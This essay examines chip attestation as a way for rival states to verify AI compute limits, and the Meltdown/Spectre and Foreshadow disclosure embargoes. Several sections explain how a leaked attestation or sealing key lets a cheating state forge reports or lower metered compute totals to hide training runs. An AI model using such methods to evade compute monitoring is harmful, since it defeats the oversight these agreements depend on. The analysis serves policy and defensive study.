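# Disclosing Flaws in Attestation Hardware When the States That Rely on It Are Rivals

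## How does a chip prove what it ran, and what fails when its root of trust breaks?

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party evidence of which processor it contains and which software that processor has loaded. The processor signs a short statement with a secret key, and the distant party checks the signature. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference description from the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives some everyday uses. A bank's server might refuse to deal with a machine that fails the check, or the owner of a valuable AI model might release it only to a device that passes.

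Researchers have recently proposed a more demanding use, in which states that agree to limit AI development could check on one another through attestations from the chips in their data centres. Those states would probably be rivals, and any weakness in the chips would also weaken their agreement. Security researchers find such weaknesses fairly often, and someone always learns of one before everyone else does. Companies and academics who wanted flaws repaired developed the customary way of handling that interval. It is unclear whether their approach would work between governments that are checking on each other, and the answer depends a good deal on how attestation works.

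### One attestation, step by step

Attestation combines two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A chip "measures" a piece of software by computing its hash. The signer makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or company.

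NVIDIA, whose chips train many of the leading AI models, publishes only an outline of its own system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the rest for the H100 chip by intercepting the messages between its parts. An attestation runs roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the chip. The key is unique to that chip and nobody can change it afterwards. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for it.
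2. When the chip starts, code in read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The chip mixes its burned-in secret with measurements of that firmware and so derives a second key pair, the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for this new key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. They run from the attestation key through the device, the provisioning authority and the chip model up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier substitutes its own stored copy of the root, in case a doctored driver has supplied a false one, and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
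4. The chip sends its report, signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
5. The verifier checks the signature. It then fetches from a second NVIDIA service a signed list of the values that approved firmware and drivers ought to produce, and compares. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

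A verifier would normally also send a fresh random number for the chip to include in what it signs. Otherwise the chip's owner could replay last month's good report.

An AI chip works alongside an ordinary processor, which has its own attestation system. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, the verifier needs signed reports from both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA chip, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Both manufacturers' keys therefore have to be sound. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into the processor's protected environment effectively undermines the AI chip's guarantees too.

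The read-only code measures the first program, and each program measures the next before starting it. Nothing measures the read-only code itself. Birkholz and colleagues call such components "roots of trust". The device generates no evidence about them, and somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. In the wider sense, the root of trust includes everything that must be sound before any attestation should be believed: the underlying hardware, the keys inside it, and the manufacturer's certificates.

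### From software identity to a compute limit

All this establishes which software a chip loaded, but not the size of the training run it took part in, and most proposed AI agreements depend on that size. They usually set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines as a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. That limit is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the paper estimates for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

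To connect attestation to such a limit, the attested software must itself keep the count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. Meters on the chip record clock cycles or another sign of activity, ideally inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip signs the totals, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm that they came from that chip.

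Even if a state accurately reports the computation used in each declared run, it could still hide other runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, suggests recording on every signed certificate the chip-hours that the work used, then comparing the total with what the chips could have done. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips and says they ran continuously for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If its certificates cover only 5 million, the state would have to explain the missing 2.2 million. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible working rate for an H100, those hours amount to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or three times the limit in the draft agreement.

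Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose chips make the attestations, and the verifier is the party that examines them.

It is not settled how heavily an agreement would rely on attestation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design in which on-chip firmware occasionally saves snapshots of a model in training for inspectors to collect later. Of the eight more recent proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include on-chip verification mechanisms and seven include on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access and develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms in the meantime, because finer control would permit more use of the chips with fewer inspections. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation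 AI chips are robust enough, and they treat on-chip verification as one layer among several. The immediate danger from a broken chip is therefore perhaps smaller than it sounds, but it would grow as attestation replaced inspections, because the parties would no longer have those inspections to rely on if the attestations turned out to be worthless.

### Two states and one manufacturer

In a simplified example, two rival states, A and B, have agreed to a compute limit. Each is a prover because it runs large data centres, and a verifier because it examines the other's reports. A company in A makes the chips. This example would fairly represent an agreement between the United States and China that relied on NVIDIA's chips.

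When B checks a report from A's data centre, nearly everything it relies on comes from a manufacturer under A's laws: the burned-in keys, the certificates, the revocation service and the list of approved values. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from together issuing valid attestations for a machine that offers none of the promised protection. Baker and colleagues suggest partial remedies. The parties might revoke the designer's authority to approve firmware and give it to the verifier, or jointly work out the list of approved values. Another remedy is to take a random sample of chips apart, layer by layer, and compare the circuits with the published design. Baker and colleagues think these problems may be solvable, but nobody has yet solved them at this scale.

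A has a different problem, because B's chips are in B's buildings. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes additional attacks possible, so a verifier might reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same model on someone else's. Manufacturers generally don't promise to resist sophisticated physical attacks. That may be tolerable for a cloud customer, but it is much less so when the party with the motive to cheat is a government with its own laboratories. According to *πCreds* (2026), researchers have shown that extracting attestation keys through physical access to a machine's memory connection is practical.

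### What a broken root changes

Most flaws in a computer do not break attestation, and attestation even helps with fixing them. Suppose the manufacturer finds a bug in a driver and issues a corrected version. The new version has a different hash, so A and B can tell from the next round of reports which machines still run the old one, without relying on anyone's claim to have updated.

A flaw in the root of trust removes that help, because the reports themselves are now in question. Anyone who copies an attestation key can sign a report about any software, whether or not it is running, and the signature will pass every check listed above. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites the ÆPIC Leak, a mistake in the internal code of Intel processors that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), discussing the earlier Foreshadow attack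 in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, found that one leaked key could sign for any number of fake machines until Intel revoked it, because Intel's scheme deliberately hid which machine had signed.

NVIDIA's certificates identify the individual chip, which makes it easier to revoke a key known to have leaked. This helps a cloud customer worried about impostors, but it helps less under a compute limit, because a cheating prover doesn't need to invent a machine. It can forge reports using the identities of chips it has openly declared and falsify only the count.

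A flaw that allows forgery also weakens honest reports as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that B starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that A is exceeding the limit. If only one cheat in a thousand could forge a clean report, receiving one lowers B's suspicion to about 0.01 per cent. If B learns that any cheat could forge one, the same report leaves the suspicion at 10 per cent. Even if A has kept to the limit throughout, it can no longer use its reports to show this. Older reports also become doubtful, because a signature does not record whether somebody else held a copy of the key on the day of signing. B would have to decide how many months of old reports to discount, probably without knowing when anyone first knew of the flaw.

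A patch closes the hole through which the key escaped, but any copy already taken still works. The manufacturer therefore also has to re-provision the repaired chips, issuing them new attestation keys so that verifiers can trust them again. In outline, the owner installs the corrected firmware, the chip obtains a new key and certificate, the manufacturer revokes the old certificates and publishes new approved values, and verifiers stop accepting anything signed with the old keys. NVIDIA's design automates part of this because the chip derives its attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware, so corrected firmware yields a different key.

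This works only if the chip holds a deeper secret that the thief did not copy. Without one, the manufacturer cannot tell a repaired chip requesting a new key from a thief requesting one with the old key. If the device identity key itself has leaked, the thief can certify new attestation keys at will. Nobody can rewrite that key in a finished chip, so the chip may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues observe that flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, around the number of data-centre chips that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Even where a firmware update is enough, A and B would go through a period in which only some of the chips had trustworthy keys.

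### Coordinated disclosure and what an embargo assumes

The computer industry has argued for decades over what someone who finds such a flaw should do. Publishing at once warns users but also helps attackers, while saying nothing leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw, and publication follows when a fix is ready. In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, Manion (2018) explained the practice to a US Senate committee on behalf of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such disclosures for about thirty years.

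Manion describes five phases. In the first, discovery, somebody finds the flaw. The finder then reports it to the manufacturer or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. In triage, the recipient confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is. During repair, which he calls remediation, the manufacturer and its partners develop and test a fix and plan the announcement. The last phase is publication. A longer list from CERT/CC adds deployment, when users install the fix. For attestation hardware, deployment would have to include re-provisioning.

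Processor flaws are harder to handle under this procedure because they tend to involve many companies. Manion considers disclosure between one finder and one company largely solved, but disclosure among many companies unsolved. Fixing a processor flaw may require changes from both the chip maker and operating system makers, and a full fix may have to wait for the next generation of hardware. Each additional party also raises the chance of a leak. Manion says the hard questions are "How much information should be released? To whom? And when?" The order in which the parties should be told is also disputed.

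An embargo is the agreed period of secrecy between the report of a flaw and its publication. CERT/CC describes it as an informal, social agreement not to publish until some future time, between independent parties who act in the interest of getting fixes to users while keeping the attackers' advantage small. This definition assumes that the parties share that motive. Intel and its competitors can share such a secret because they all lose if customers get hurt, and none of them makes money by breaking into the others' machines. Coordinators sometimes leave out a company if they doubt it will cooperate. Manion would apply a similar test to governments, and says companies could choose to inform the ones they trust to keep the embargo and use the information only for defence.

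The record under these conditions is good. In tens of thousands of cases, Manion could recall only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told in confidence. But this count leaves out recipients who quietly used what they knew without leaking it. That omission may not matter much among software companies, but it is the main worry between A and B.

Each state has conflicting interests in a flaw in the shared chips. As a verifier, A wants the flaw repaired, because it cannot rely on B's reports until then. As a prover, A could gain from a flaw that B doesn't know about, because it could exceed the limit and sign reports that show less. The same is true of B. If the manufacturer tells only its own government, A gets that opportunity. If it tells both, each state can forge its reports until the flaw is repaired, and each knows that the other can too. Either could do this without breaking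 the embargo, in CERT/CC's sense, because the agreement forbids publishing the flaw, which a state forging reports would want to keep secret anyway.

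## Who knew about Meltdown and Spectre before the public did?

Meltdown and Spectre are a group of related flaws in processors that the United States and China both use. Intel and a growing number of other companies kept the flaws secret for seven months, until January 2018, while they worked on repairs. Those companies came to include Chinese firms, but Intel did not warn the US government. Two committees of Congress later asked for explanations, so the record of who knew, and when, is unusually full.

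Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early, a technique called speculative execution. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces from which a hostile program can work out data it should not see. Meltdown got through the barrier between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system, while Spectre made other programs leak their own data. *Today's CPU vulnerability* (Linton and Parseghian, 2018), one of Google's announcements of the flaws, reported that an attacker could read passwords and encryption keys, among other data. An attack from one virtual machine, the slice of a computer that a cloud customer rents, could also reach another customer's memory on the same computer. The attacker first had to run code on the machine, which any customer of a shared cloud server can do.

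Meltdown let a spy read other people's data on shared computers. It did not let a prover forge attestation reports, but it is still a useful precedent because the flaw was in hardware that rival states relied on, and the repair depended on a manufacturer in one of those states.

### From the first report to publication

Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, discovered Meltdown and Spectre in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Horn (2018) says he reported them on 1 June to Intel, AMD and Arm, the three main processor designers. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, which would have meant 30 August. But the repairs required changes to both operating systems and the processors' internal code, so Google agreed to wait. AMD told Congress that Google extended the deadline twice, to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to the Reuters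 report *Intel hid security flaws from U.S. officials until they were leaked*, published by Global News.

Other companies learned of the flaws in stages. *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019), a talk by a maintainer of the Linux kernel, gives a month-by-month account. Microsoft and Apple were told in August. Red Hat and SUSE, which sell versions of Linux, were told in September, but Intel gave each a separate team to deal with and did not let them talk to each other. The maintainers of the kernel itself, which all versions of Linux share, found out later still. One of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, told a conference that some maintainers first heard rumours on 25 October, and only because another large maker of operating systems had pressed Intel to tell them (eWeek, 2018). Intel described Spectre to them on 21 December, less than two weeks before publication.

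By then, work on the repair had started to reveal the secret, because Linux developers work in public. In mid-2017 researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria had published a Linux patch called KAISER to fix a much less serious weakness. That autumn they noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft pressing Linux to adopt it, sometimes without giving a reason. According to one of the Graz group quoted in the Taipei Times, Amazon found that a patch made some operations take about 400 per cent longer and still wanted every Linux user to install it. Few people would accept such a slowdown to fix a minor weakness. In November Microsoft put a similar change into test versions of Windows, where an outside researcher spotted it. One observer, quoted by Willison (2018) in *14th January 2018*, thought the Linux work looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from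 a deadline".

The Graz researchers concluded that the companies were hiding something worse, and on 3 December they got a Meltdown attack to work. Thomas Prescher of the security firm Cyberus Technology had done so a few days earlier, after discussing a July blog post in which the researcher Anders Fogh described trying the same thing and failing. Both groups reported to Intel at about the same time, and on 13 December Intel replied that others had found the flaws first. At least two groups outside the circle therefore knew about Meltdown a month before the public did. If a third group had found it and kept quiet, Intel would have had no obvious way of knowing.

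On 2 January 2018 the British technology news site The Register put the clues together in *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018). The story drew on the Linux patches, from which somebody had removed the explanatory comments, and on test versions of Windows. It also quoted an email, sent to a public Linux mailing list over Christmas, in which an AMD engineer explained why AMD's chips did not need the patch. His use of the word "speculative" pointed to the cause. Google and the chip makers disclosed the flaws the next day, six days before the agreed date. Linton and Parseghian wrote that press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

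Intel called The Register's report a leak, but most of the evidence in it was already public. The embargo failed because thousands of people could see the fixes being developed.

### Who heard early and who heard from the news

Intel declined to identify the companies it had briefed, but the Wall Street Journal named several a few weeks later in a report that Fox Business republished as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. Intel (2018) answered the House Energy and Commerce Committee in a letter of 31 January. Kim (2018), in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*, gave Arm's account to the Senate Commerce Committee on 11 July, at the same hearing where Manion spoke for CERT/CC. According to MeriTalk (2018), the committee's chairman, John Thune, said at that hearing that Huawei had known about the flaws before they were made public.

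| Who | When they learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | Horn |
| Companies that design their own chips on Arm's architecture | Within 10 days of 1 June | Kim |
| Microsoft | Soon after 1 June, or in August | Taipei Times; Gleixner |
| Amazon | Before publication | Fox Business |
| Lenovo | Before publication | Fox Business, confirmed by Lenovo |
| Alibaba | Before publication | Fox Business, from an unnamed person familiar with the company |
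| Huawei | Before publication | MeriTalk, quoting Thune |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | 3 January 2018, from news reports | Fox Business, quoting a DHS official |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Not before publication, by the account of Rob Joyce, the White House's top cybersecurity official | Fox Business |
| CERT/CC | 3 January 2018, from the publication | Intel |
| Joyent, a smaller US cloud firm | From the publication | Fox Business |

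The evidence for the bottom half of the table varies in strength. DHS and CERT/CC had no reason to pretend they didn't know, and Intel's letter is consistent with their accounts. Joyce's statement on Twitter that the NSA "did not know about these flaws" is harder to assess. It may well be true, but an agency that had known about the flaws and used them would have been unlikely to say so.

Thune said that one company, IBM, reported contacting the US government before 3 January. Press accounts of the hearing leave out which office IBM contacted, when, and how much it disclosed. The usual summary, that the government heard nothing until the news broke, is therefore slightly too strong, although it seems right for the agencies responsible for warning others.

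The companies told early were mostly large ones. Joyent was left out, and its chief technology officer, Bryan Cantrill, told the Wall Street Journal, "Other folks had a six-month head start." Debian, a version of Linux produced by volunteers, was also left out. Kroah-Hartman thought this left most of the world unprepared, because most Linux users run either Debian or their own kernel.

### Whether Beijing knew

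Chinese companies, including Lenovo by its own account, had the information before the public did. That the Chinese government had it too is an inference. The best-known statement of it came from Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who ran a security company. He told the Wall Street Journal it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners, because the authorities there routinely monitor such communications. After the Senate hearing, Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* reported that witnesses thought the companies had probably passed the information to the government. Nobody at the hearing is reported to have produced evidence that they did.

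The companies' replies do not settle the matter either, because they address only whether the companies told the government. A spokeswoman for Alibaba's cloud business called the idea that it might have shared the information with the government "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo pointed to its nondisclosure agreement with Intel. Williams had suggested that the government was listening in, which a nondisclosure agreement would not prevent.

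The researchers whom the Wall Street Journal consulted had seen no evidence that anybody misused the information, but this is limited reassurance because an attack might leave no trace. Kim acknowledged that Arm has no way to detect whether someone has exploited the flaws. Another witness, Sri Sridharan of the Florida Center for Cybersecurity, made the same point about the roughly twenty years that the weakness existed before anyone reported it.

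Even if Beijing did learn early, how early is uncertain. According to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs*, a leaked Intel memo gives 29 November as the date of the notice to one group of computer makers. If Lenovo was in that group, it learned of the flaws five weeks before publication. A company that heard from Arm in June would have had nearly seven months. Either might be enough time to spy on cloud computers, but the difference would matter a good deal to a state deciding how much of its own data to treat as exposed. Nobody has published the dates when Lenovo, Alibaba or Huawei learned of the flaws.

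I would not, on this evidence, go further than saying that Beijing had a good opportunity to learn of the flaws before Washington did.

### Why nobody warned the governments

On 24 January 2018 the House committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It asked who had proposed the embargo, whether each company had analysed how the secrecy might harm critical infrastructure and other technology companies, and when CERT/CC and US-CERT, the emergency response team within DHS, had learned of the flaws. The committee also expressed doubts about "embargos regarding cybersecurity vulnerabilities in general", as CyberScoop quoted the letter. None of the seven companies had told CERT/CC or US-CERT before the flaws were made public, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

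Each company could point to somebody else, or to the lack of a rule. Google set the deadline but left the decision about governments to the chip makers, as it usually does. AMD noted that reporting flaws to the authorities was voluntary, according to SC Media's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal*. (China has since made such reporting compulsory for manufacturers, under a rule of 2021.)

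Intel wrote that before the leak it had told only companies that could help protect users, because telling others would have increased the risk of exposure without speeding up the repairs. It also wrote that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but that the flaws became public before it could. News reports also said that Intel saw no need to tell the authorities because no hacker had used the flaws. In the letter, Intel made that remark when answering questions about the embargo's effects on critical infrastructure and on other technology companies. When the committee asked about US-CERT, Intel mentioned only the leak.

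Intel's test, which did not consider nationality, helps explain why Chinese companies knew before DHS did. Computer makers can install new code in the machines they sell, and cloud companies can update their servers, whichever country the companies are in. A government department can update only its own computers.

The planned briefing would not have much changed the order in which people learned of the flaws. Intel had not yet told the US government on 3 January, so it could have given at most six days' notice before the planned disclosure on 9 January. Microsoft's Government Security Program gives qualifying governments a similar five days' notice before publication, according to Manion. That notice would have been due on 4 January, when newspapers had already reported Meltdown.

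At the Senate hearing, Kim said Arm had kept the news from officials because the flaws were so complex that the situation was unprecedented, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Manion thought the delay was probably too long, especially for a new type of flaw, and said he was "stumped" as to why the industry had abandoned its habit of telling the government promptly. Intel declined to send a witness. Its spokesman would not say why, but told CyberScoop that the company had been working with the committee since January (*Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*).

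Manion did acknowledge that once a company warns one government, it faces a difficult choice about which others to warn. Companies had told him, or said publicly, that they wanted to treat governments fairly, and governments are their customers as well as their regulators. He also doubted that leaving out foreign companies would keep such information from foreign governments, because the repair needs too many people outside the United States. This complicates an AI agreement, because even if the manufacturer promised to tell neither state, it would still have to brief firms in both, giving each state chances to learn of the flaw.

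### What the embargo bought, and what the leak cost

Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" overall, but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. Intel, AMD and Arm worked together on the repairs even though they are competitors. When the news broke, Microsoft, Google and Amazon could say that their cloud customers were largely protected. This was probably the embargo's most important result, since those customers were among the people most at risk. If Google had published after its usual 90 days, the protections might well not have been ready.

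The secrecy itself caused some of the damage. Intel kept the Linux companies from conferring until the last week of December, so each wrote its own solutions. When developers could discuss Spectre openly, they had three competing sets of patches, which Gleixner described in his slides as "All broken". After ten days of this, he wrote to colleagues that they were exhausted and should take a break over the weekend.

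The early publication made matters worse, though perhaps by less than the companies implied. It came a week before Microsoft had planned to restart its cloud servers. It also disrupted coordination between the companies. In the final hours, Intel stopped consulting its partners about its statement, and AMD released its own shortly before Intel's conference call. US-CERT, which had no time to study the problem, first linked to advice that only replacing the processor would fully fix it, and later told users to install the patches instead. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, was still testing a fix on 19 January.

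Several of the first repairs were faulty. Intel's update to its processors' internal code made some computers unstable, and a Windows update stopped some machines with AMD chips from starting. The first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 was worse because it let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Manion attributed these failures to the complexity of the hardware and, in some cases, to a lack of time. Six more days would probably not have fixed Intel's update, because the company had been able to work on it since June. They would not have helped DigitalOcean much either if it was not going to be told anything until 9 January.

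The repairs also slowed computers. The Register estimated early on that the slowdown would be between 5 and 30 per cent, depending on the task and the processor. Manion advised operators of industrial control systems to test the updates thoroughly before installing them, and thought individual users might gain little from installing them. A state whose data centres faced a similar slowdown would have a legitimate reason to delay a repair, but its rival might find it hard to tell whether the state was delaying for that reason or because it wanted to leave the flaw in place.

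### What changed afterwards

The senators were unhappy, but they disagreed about whether to legislate. Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's suppliers to notify DHS promptly of flaws that could weaken federal systems. Thune told reporters he would prefer the industry to change without a mandate from Congress. He and Greg Walden, the chairman of the House committee, then wrote about improving coordination to CERT/CC, which replied on 26 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

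Some companies had already begun giving earlier notice, voluntarily but while Congress was asking questions. When researchers found a further variant in 2018, Arm brought its chief architect from Cambridge to brief DHS before publication. It also told the affected manufacturers about a month ahead, whereas most of them had not been told of the first variants until January. Thune said several companies had given the government more than a month's notice of the newer variants.

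Intel's formal commitments were narrower. On 11 January 2018 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, published a "Security-First Pledge", in which Intel promised to identify significant flaws publicly, following the rules of responsible disclosure, as AppleInsider reported. In a letter to the House three weeks later, Intel defended those rules and said it was still working out what lessons to draw. Neither document commits Intel to warning any government before publication, and everything Intel did in 2017 is compatible with the pledge.

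The Linux developers made the most detailed changes. Kroah-Hartman said that Intel was already handling things better by August 2018, when the Foreshadow flaw became public. Another developer wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, a mailing-list discussion, that Intel had this time let everyone involved talk to each other. But chip makers' lawyers still wanted nondisclosure agreements, and the kernel developers are a loose community with no formal body that could sign one. By 2019 the developers had written their own procedure, which used a memorandum of understanding instead of a nondisclosure agreement.

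Under the current version, the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*, a company or researcher with a flaw to report contacts a small group of security officers, who set up an encrypted mailing list for that flaw and propose developers to repair it. Those developers agree to the memorandum before they learn any details. They may bring in other experts, and the reporting party has five working days to object. Nobody on the list may discuss the flaw elsewhere or use an employer's shared computers to work on the patches. The embargo should last only as long as the repair requires, and when it ends everyone gets the fix at the same time. *Documentation*, Cook's 2023 revision of the text, spelled out that nobody gets advance notice of fixes, so a government could not expect an early warning from Linux.

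The procedure also calls for the reporting party to list every other organisation that knows about the flaw or should, so that developers know whom they can talk to. Such a list would also have answered most of the questions Congress asked in the first half of 2018. Two states trying to establish which of them had learned of a flaw first would want a similar list.

The developers enforce the memorandum by excluding anyone who breaks it from the current discussion and future ones, which they describe as "a highly effective deterrent in our community". That seems plausible for people whose work depends on the community's good opinion. But an intelligence agency that obtained the same messages from somebody on the list would never have signed the memorandum and would lose nothing by being excluded.

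## What did the Foreshadow embargo keep secret?

Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of Intel's newer processors that creates enclaves and attests to what they contain, seemed to have escaped Meltdown. Anyone who tried Meltdown's method on an enclave got back a dummy value. In February 2018 the International Business Times wrote that enclaves "remain protected and completely secure". Anjuna, a company that sells software for SGX, explained on its blog why Meltdown could not reach them. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues later quoted both as examples of rumour in *Foreshadow* (2018). Some of them had told Intel on 3 January that a related attack could reach enclaves. The attack also let them forge attestations.

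### From an enclave's memory to a forged report

Intel promised in its documentation that no program outside an enclave could read the enclave's memory, whatever the program's privileges. Foreshadow read that memory through the traces that speculative execution leaves, as Meltdown had done with kernel memory, and it worked on any enclave data in the processor's fastest memory. Van Bulck and colleagues stress that the attack needed no bug in the enclave's own code, and the enclave did not even have to be running.

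This leak led to forgery because Intel's signing program, the Quoting Enclave, was itself an enclave. Each chip holds a master secret that only its key-making circuits can use. To store data on disk, an enclave gets a "sealing key" from those circuits and encrypts the data with it. The Quoting Enclave stored the machine's attestation key this way. The researchers read the sealing key from the Quoting Enclave's memory and used it to decrypt the attestation key. They could then sign a report about any software they liked.

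The researchers forged reports that convinced a remote party it was dealing with a genuine enclave, when the code was running outside SGX under the researchers' control. Intel's online attestation service approved the forgeries too. Experts had written the Quoting Enclave to erase secrets from memory as soon as it could, and nobody had ever found an obvious flaw in it. The researchers concluded that designers should avoid single points of failure, where one leak defeats every other protection.

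The researchers could also use the sealing key to decrypt an enclave's stored data, change it and seal it again, and SGX gave the owner no way to notice. This could matter for the on-chip compute meters that O'Gara and colleagues describe. If a meter saved its running total in sealed storage, a cheating prover could, without forging a signature, lower the total and let the real enclave sign the false figure.

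### Why one machine damaged trust in all of them

Intel designed SGX attestation to protect machine owners' privacy. Chips signed as members of a group, so a verifier could tell that a genuine chip had signed but not which one.

A thief who extracts the key from one laptop can use it to send attestation reports for a thousand machines that do not exist. The verifier cannot tell that these reports share a key, so it cannot distinguish them from the reports of a thousand uncompromised laptops and has to doubt those as well. For this reason, Van Bulck and colleagues thought a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all of SGX, and in their abstract they put the number of affected devices in the millions. Intel could revoke a stolen key once it knew of the theft, but a careful thief would avoid arousing suspicion.

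Two states that check each other's declared data centres would have little use for this anonymity, since each wants to know which chip is reporting. Anjuna's *Foreshadow* (2018), a blog post from the day of publication, explains that the company already used ordinary certificates for most customers because they did not need to be anonymous. But as with NVIDIA's certificates, identifying the chip gives less protection against a prover, which could repeat the attack on every chip it has declared.

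### Two reports in January

A team at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, first reported the flaw to Intel on the day that Meltdown and Spectre became public, as SecurityWeek noted. A second team, from the Technion in Israel, the University of Michigan and two Australian institutions, found the same flaw independently and reported it on 23 January. The two teams then wrote up the attack together.

Intel's engineers looked for the underlying cause and found that it affected much more than enclaves. In one variant, an ordinary program could read the operating system's memory. In another, a customer's virtual machine could read the memory of other customers on the same computer. By the usual account, which also appears in CERT/CC's *Intel processors are vulnerable to a speculative execution side-channel attack* (2018), Intel found these two variants by building on the outside researchers' work.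 But Intel's official advisory, *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018), credits four employees with discovering all three flaws, including the one in enclaves, and gives no date. If they found the enclave flaw before January, Intel knew about it for longer than anyone has reported, but nothing else suggests that they did.

Intel and its partners disclosed Foreshadow on 14 August 2018, 223 days after the Leuven report. The Meltdown embargo had lasted 216 days. Nothing on record suggests that Foreshadow leaked during its embargo, although many more people were looking for such flaws by then.

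### Who knew before August

Intel has never published a list of who was told about the flaw during the embargo. It wrote in a 2018 Q&A, *Resources and Response to Side Channel L1 Terminal Fault*, that researchers had presented the enclave flaw to "Intel and other companies in January 2018", but it didn't name the others. ("L1 Terminal Fault" is Intel's name for Foreshadow and its variants.) There is only indirect evidence of who most of them were.

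Microsoft certainly knew before publication, because Intel's published performance tests include one from 7 August that used a preview of a Windows update containing the repair. Amazon must have known too. AWS (2018), its cloud division, announced at 11 a.m. Pacific time on publication day that it had already protected every host computer in its main rental service, and no company could update so many machines in a morning. QCT's *Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2018) describes the server maker's work with Intel on both the repair and the announcement. Intel told the Linux developers "halfways early", as Gleixner put it in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, but they had some trouble getting Intel to include key people such as Kroah-Hartman.

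Smaller organisations seem to have learned of Foreshadow from the public announcement, much as they had with Meltdown. The cloud company Exoscale was still testing its fix a day later, according to Lambiel's *An important security notice regarding L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF)* (2018). Another cloud company, UpCloud, began testing when the news came out, according to its *Information regarding Foreshadow, the Intel L1 Terminal Fault vulnerability*. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system, complained that Intel had given his project no notice, as isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling* records. The same page quotes a critic who thought de Raadt too eager to publish flaws that others were still repairing, so Intel may have had reasons for not notifying OpenBSD.

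More surprisingly, there was no advance warning for the organisations that normally receive early security notices from the Xen Project, whose virtualisation software many cloud companies depend on. According to the project's *L1 Terminal Fault speculative side channel* (2018), it tried to arrange a warning, but "the discoverers ultimately did not authorise a predisclosure". The refusal probably came from Intel, since Xen's notice covers only the two variants that Intel found. It closed one route by which Chinese firms might have learned of the flaw. Huawei (2015) had applied to join Xen's advance-notice list three years earlier, promising to follow its confidentiality rules. It is not publicly known whether Intel told Huawei, Lenovo or Alibaba directly, as companies had done with Meltdown.

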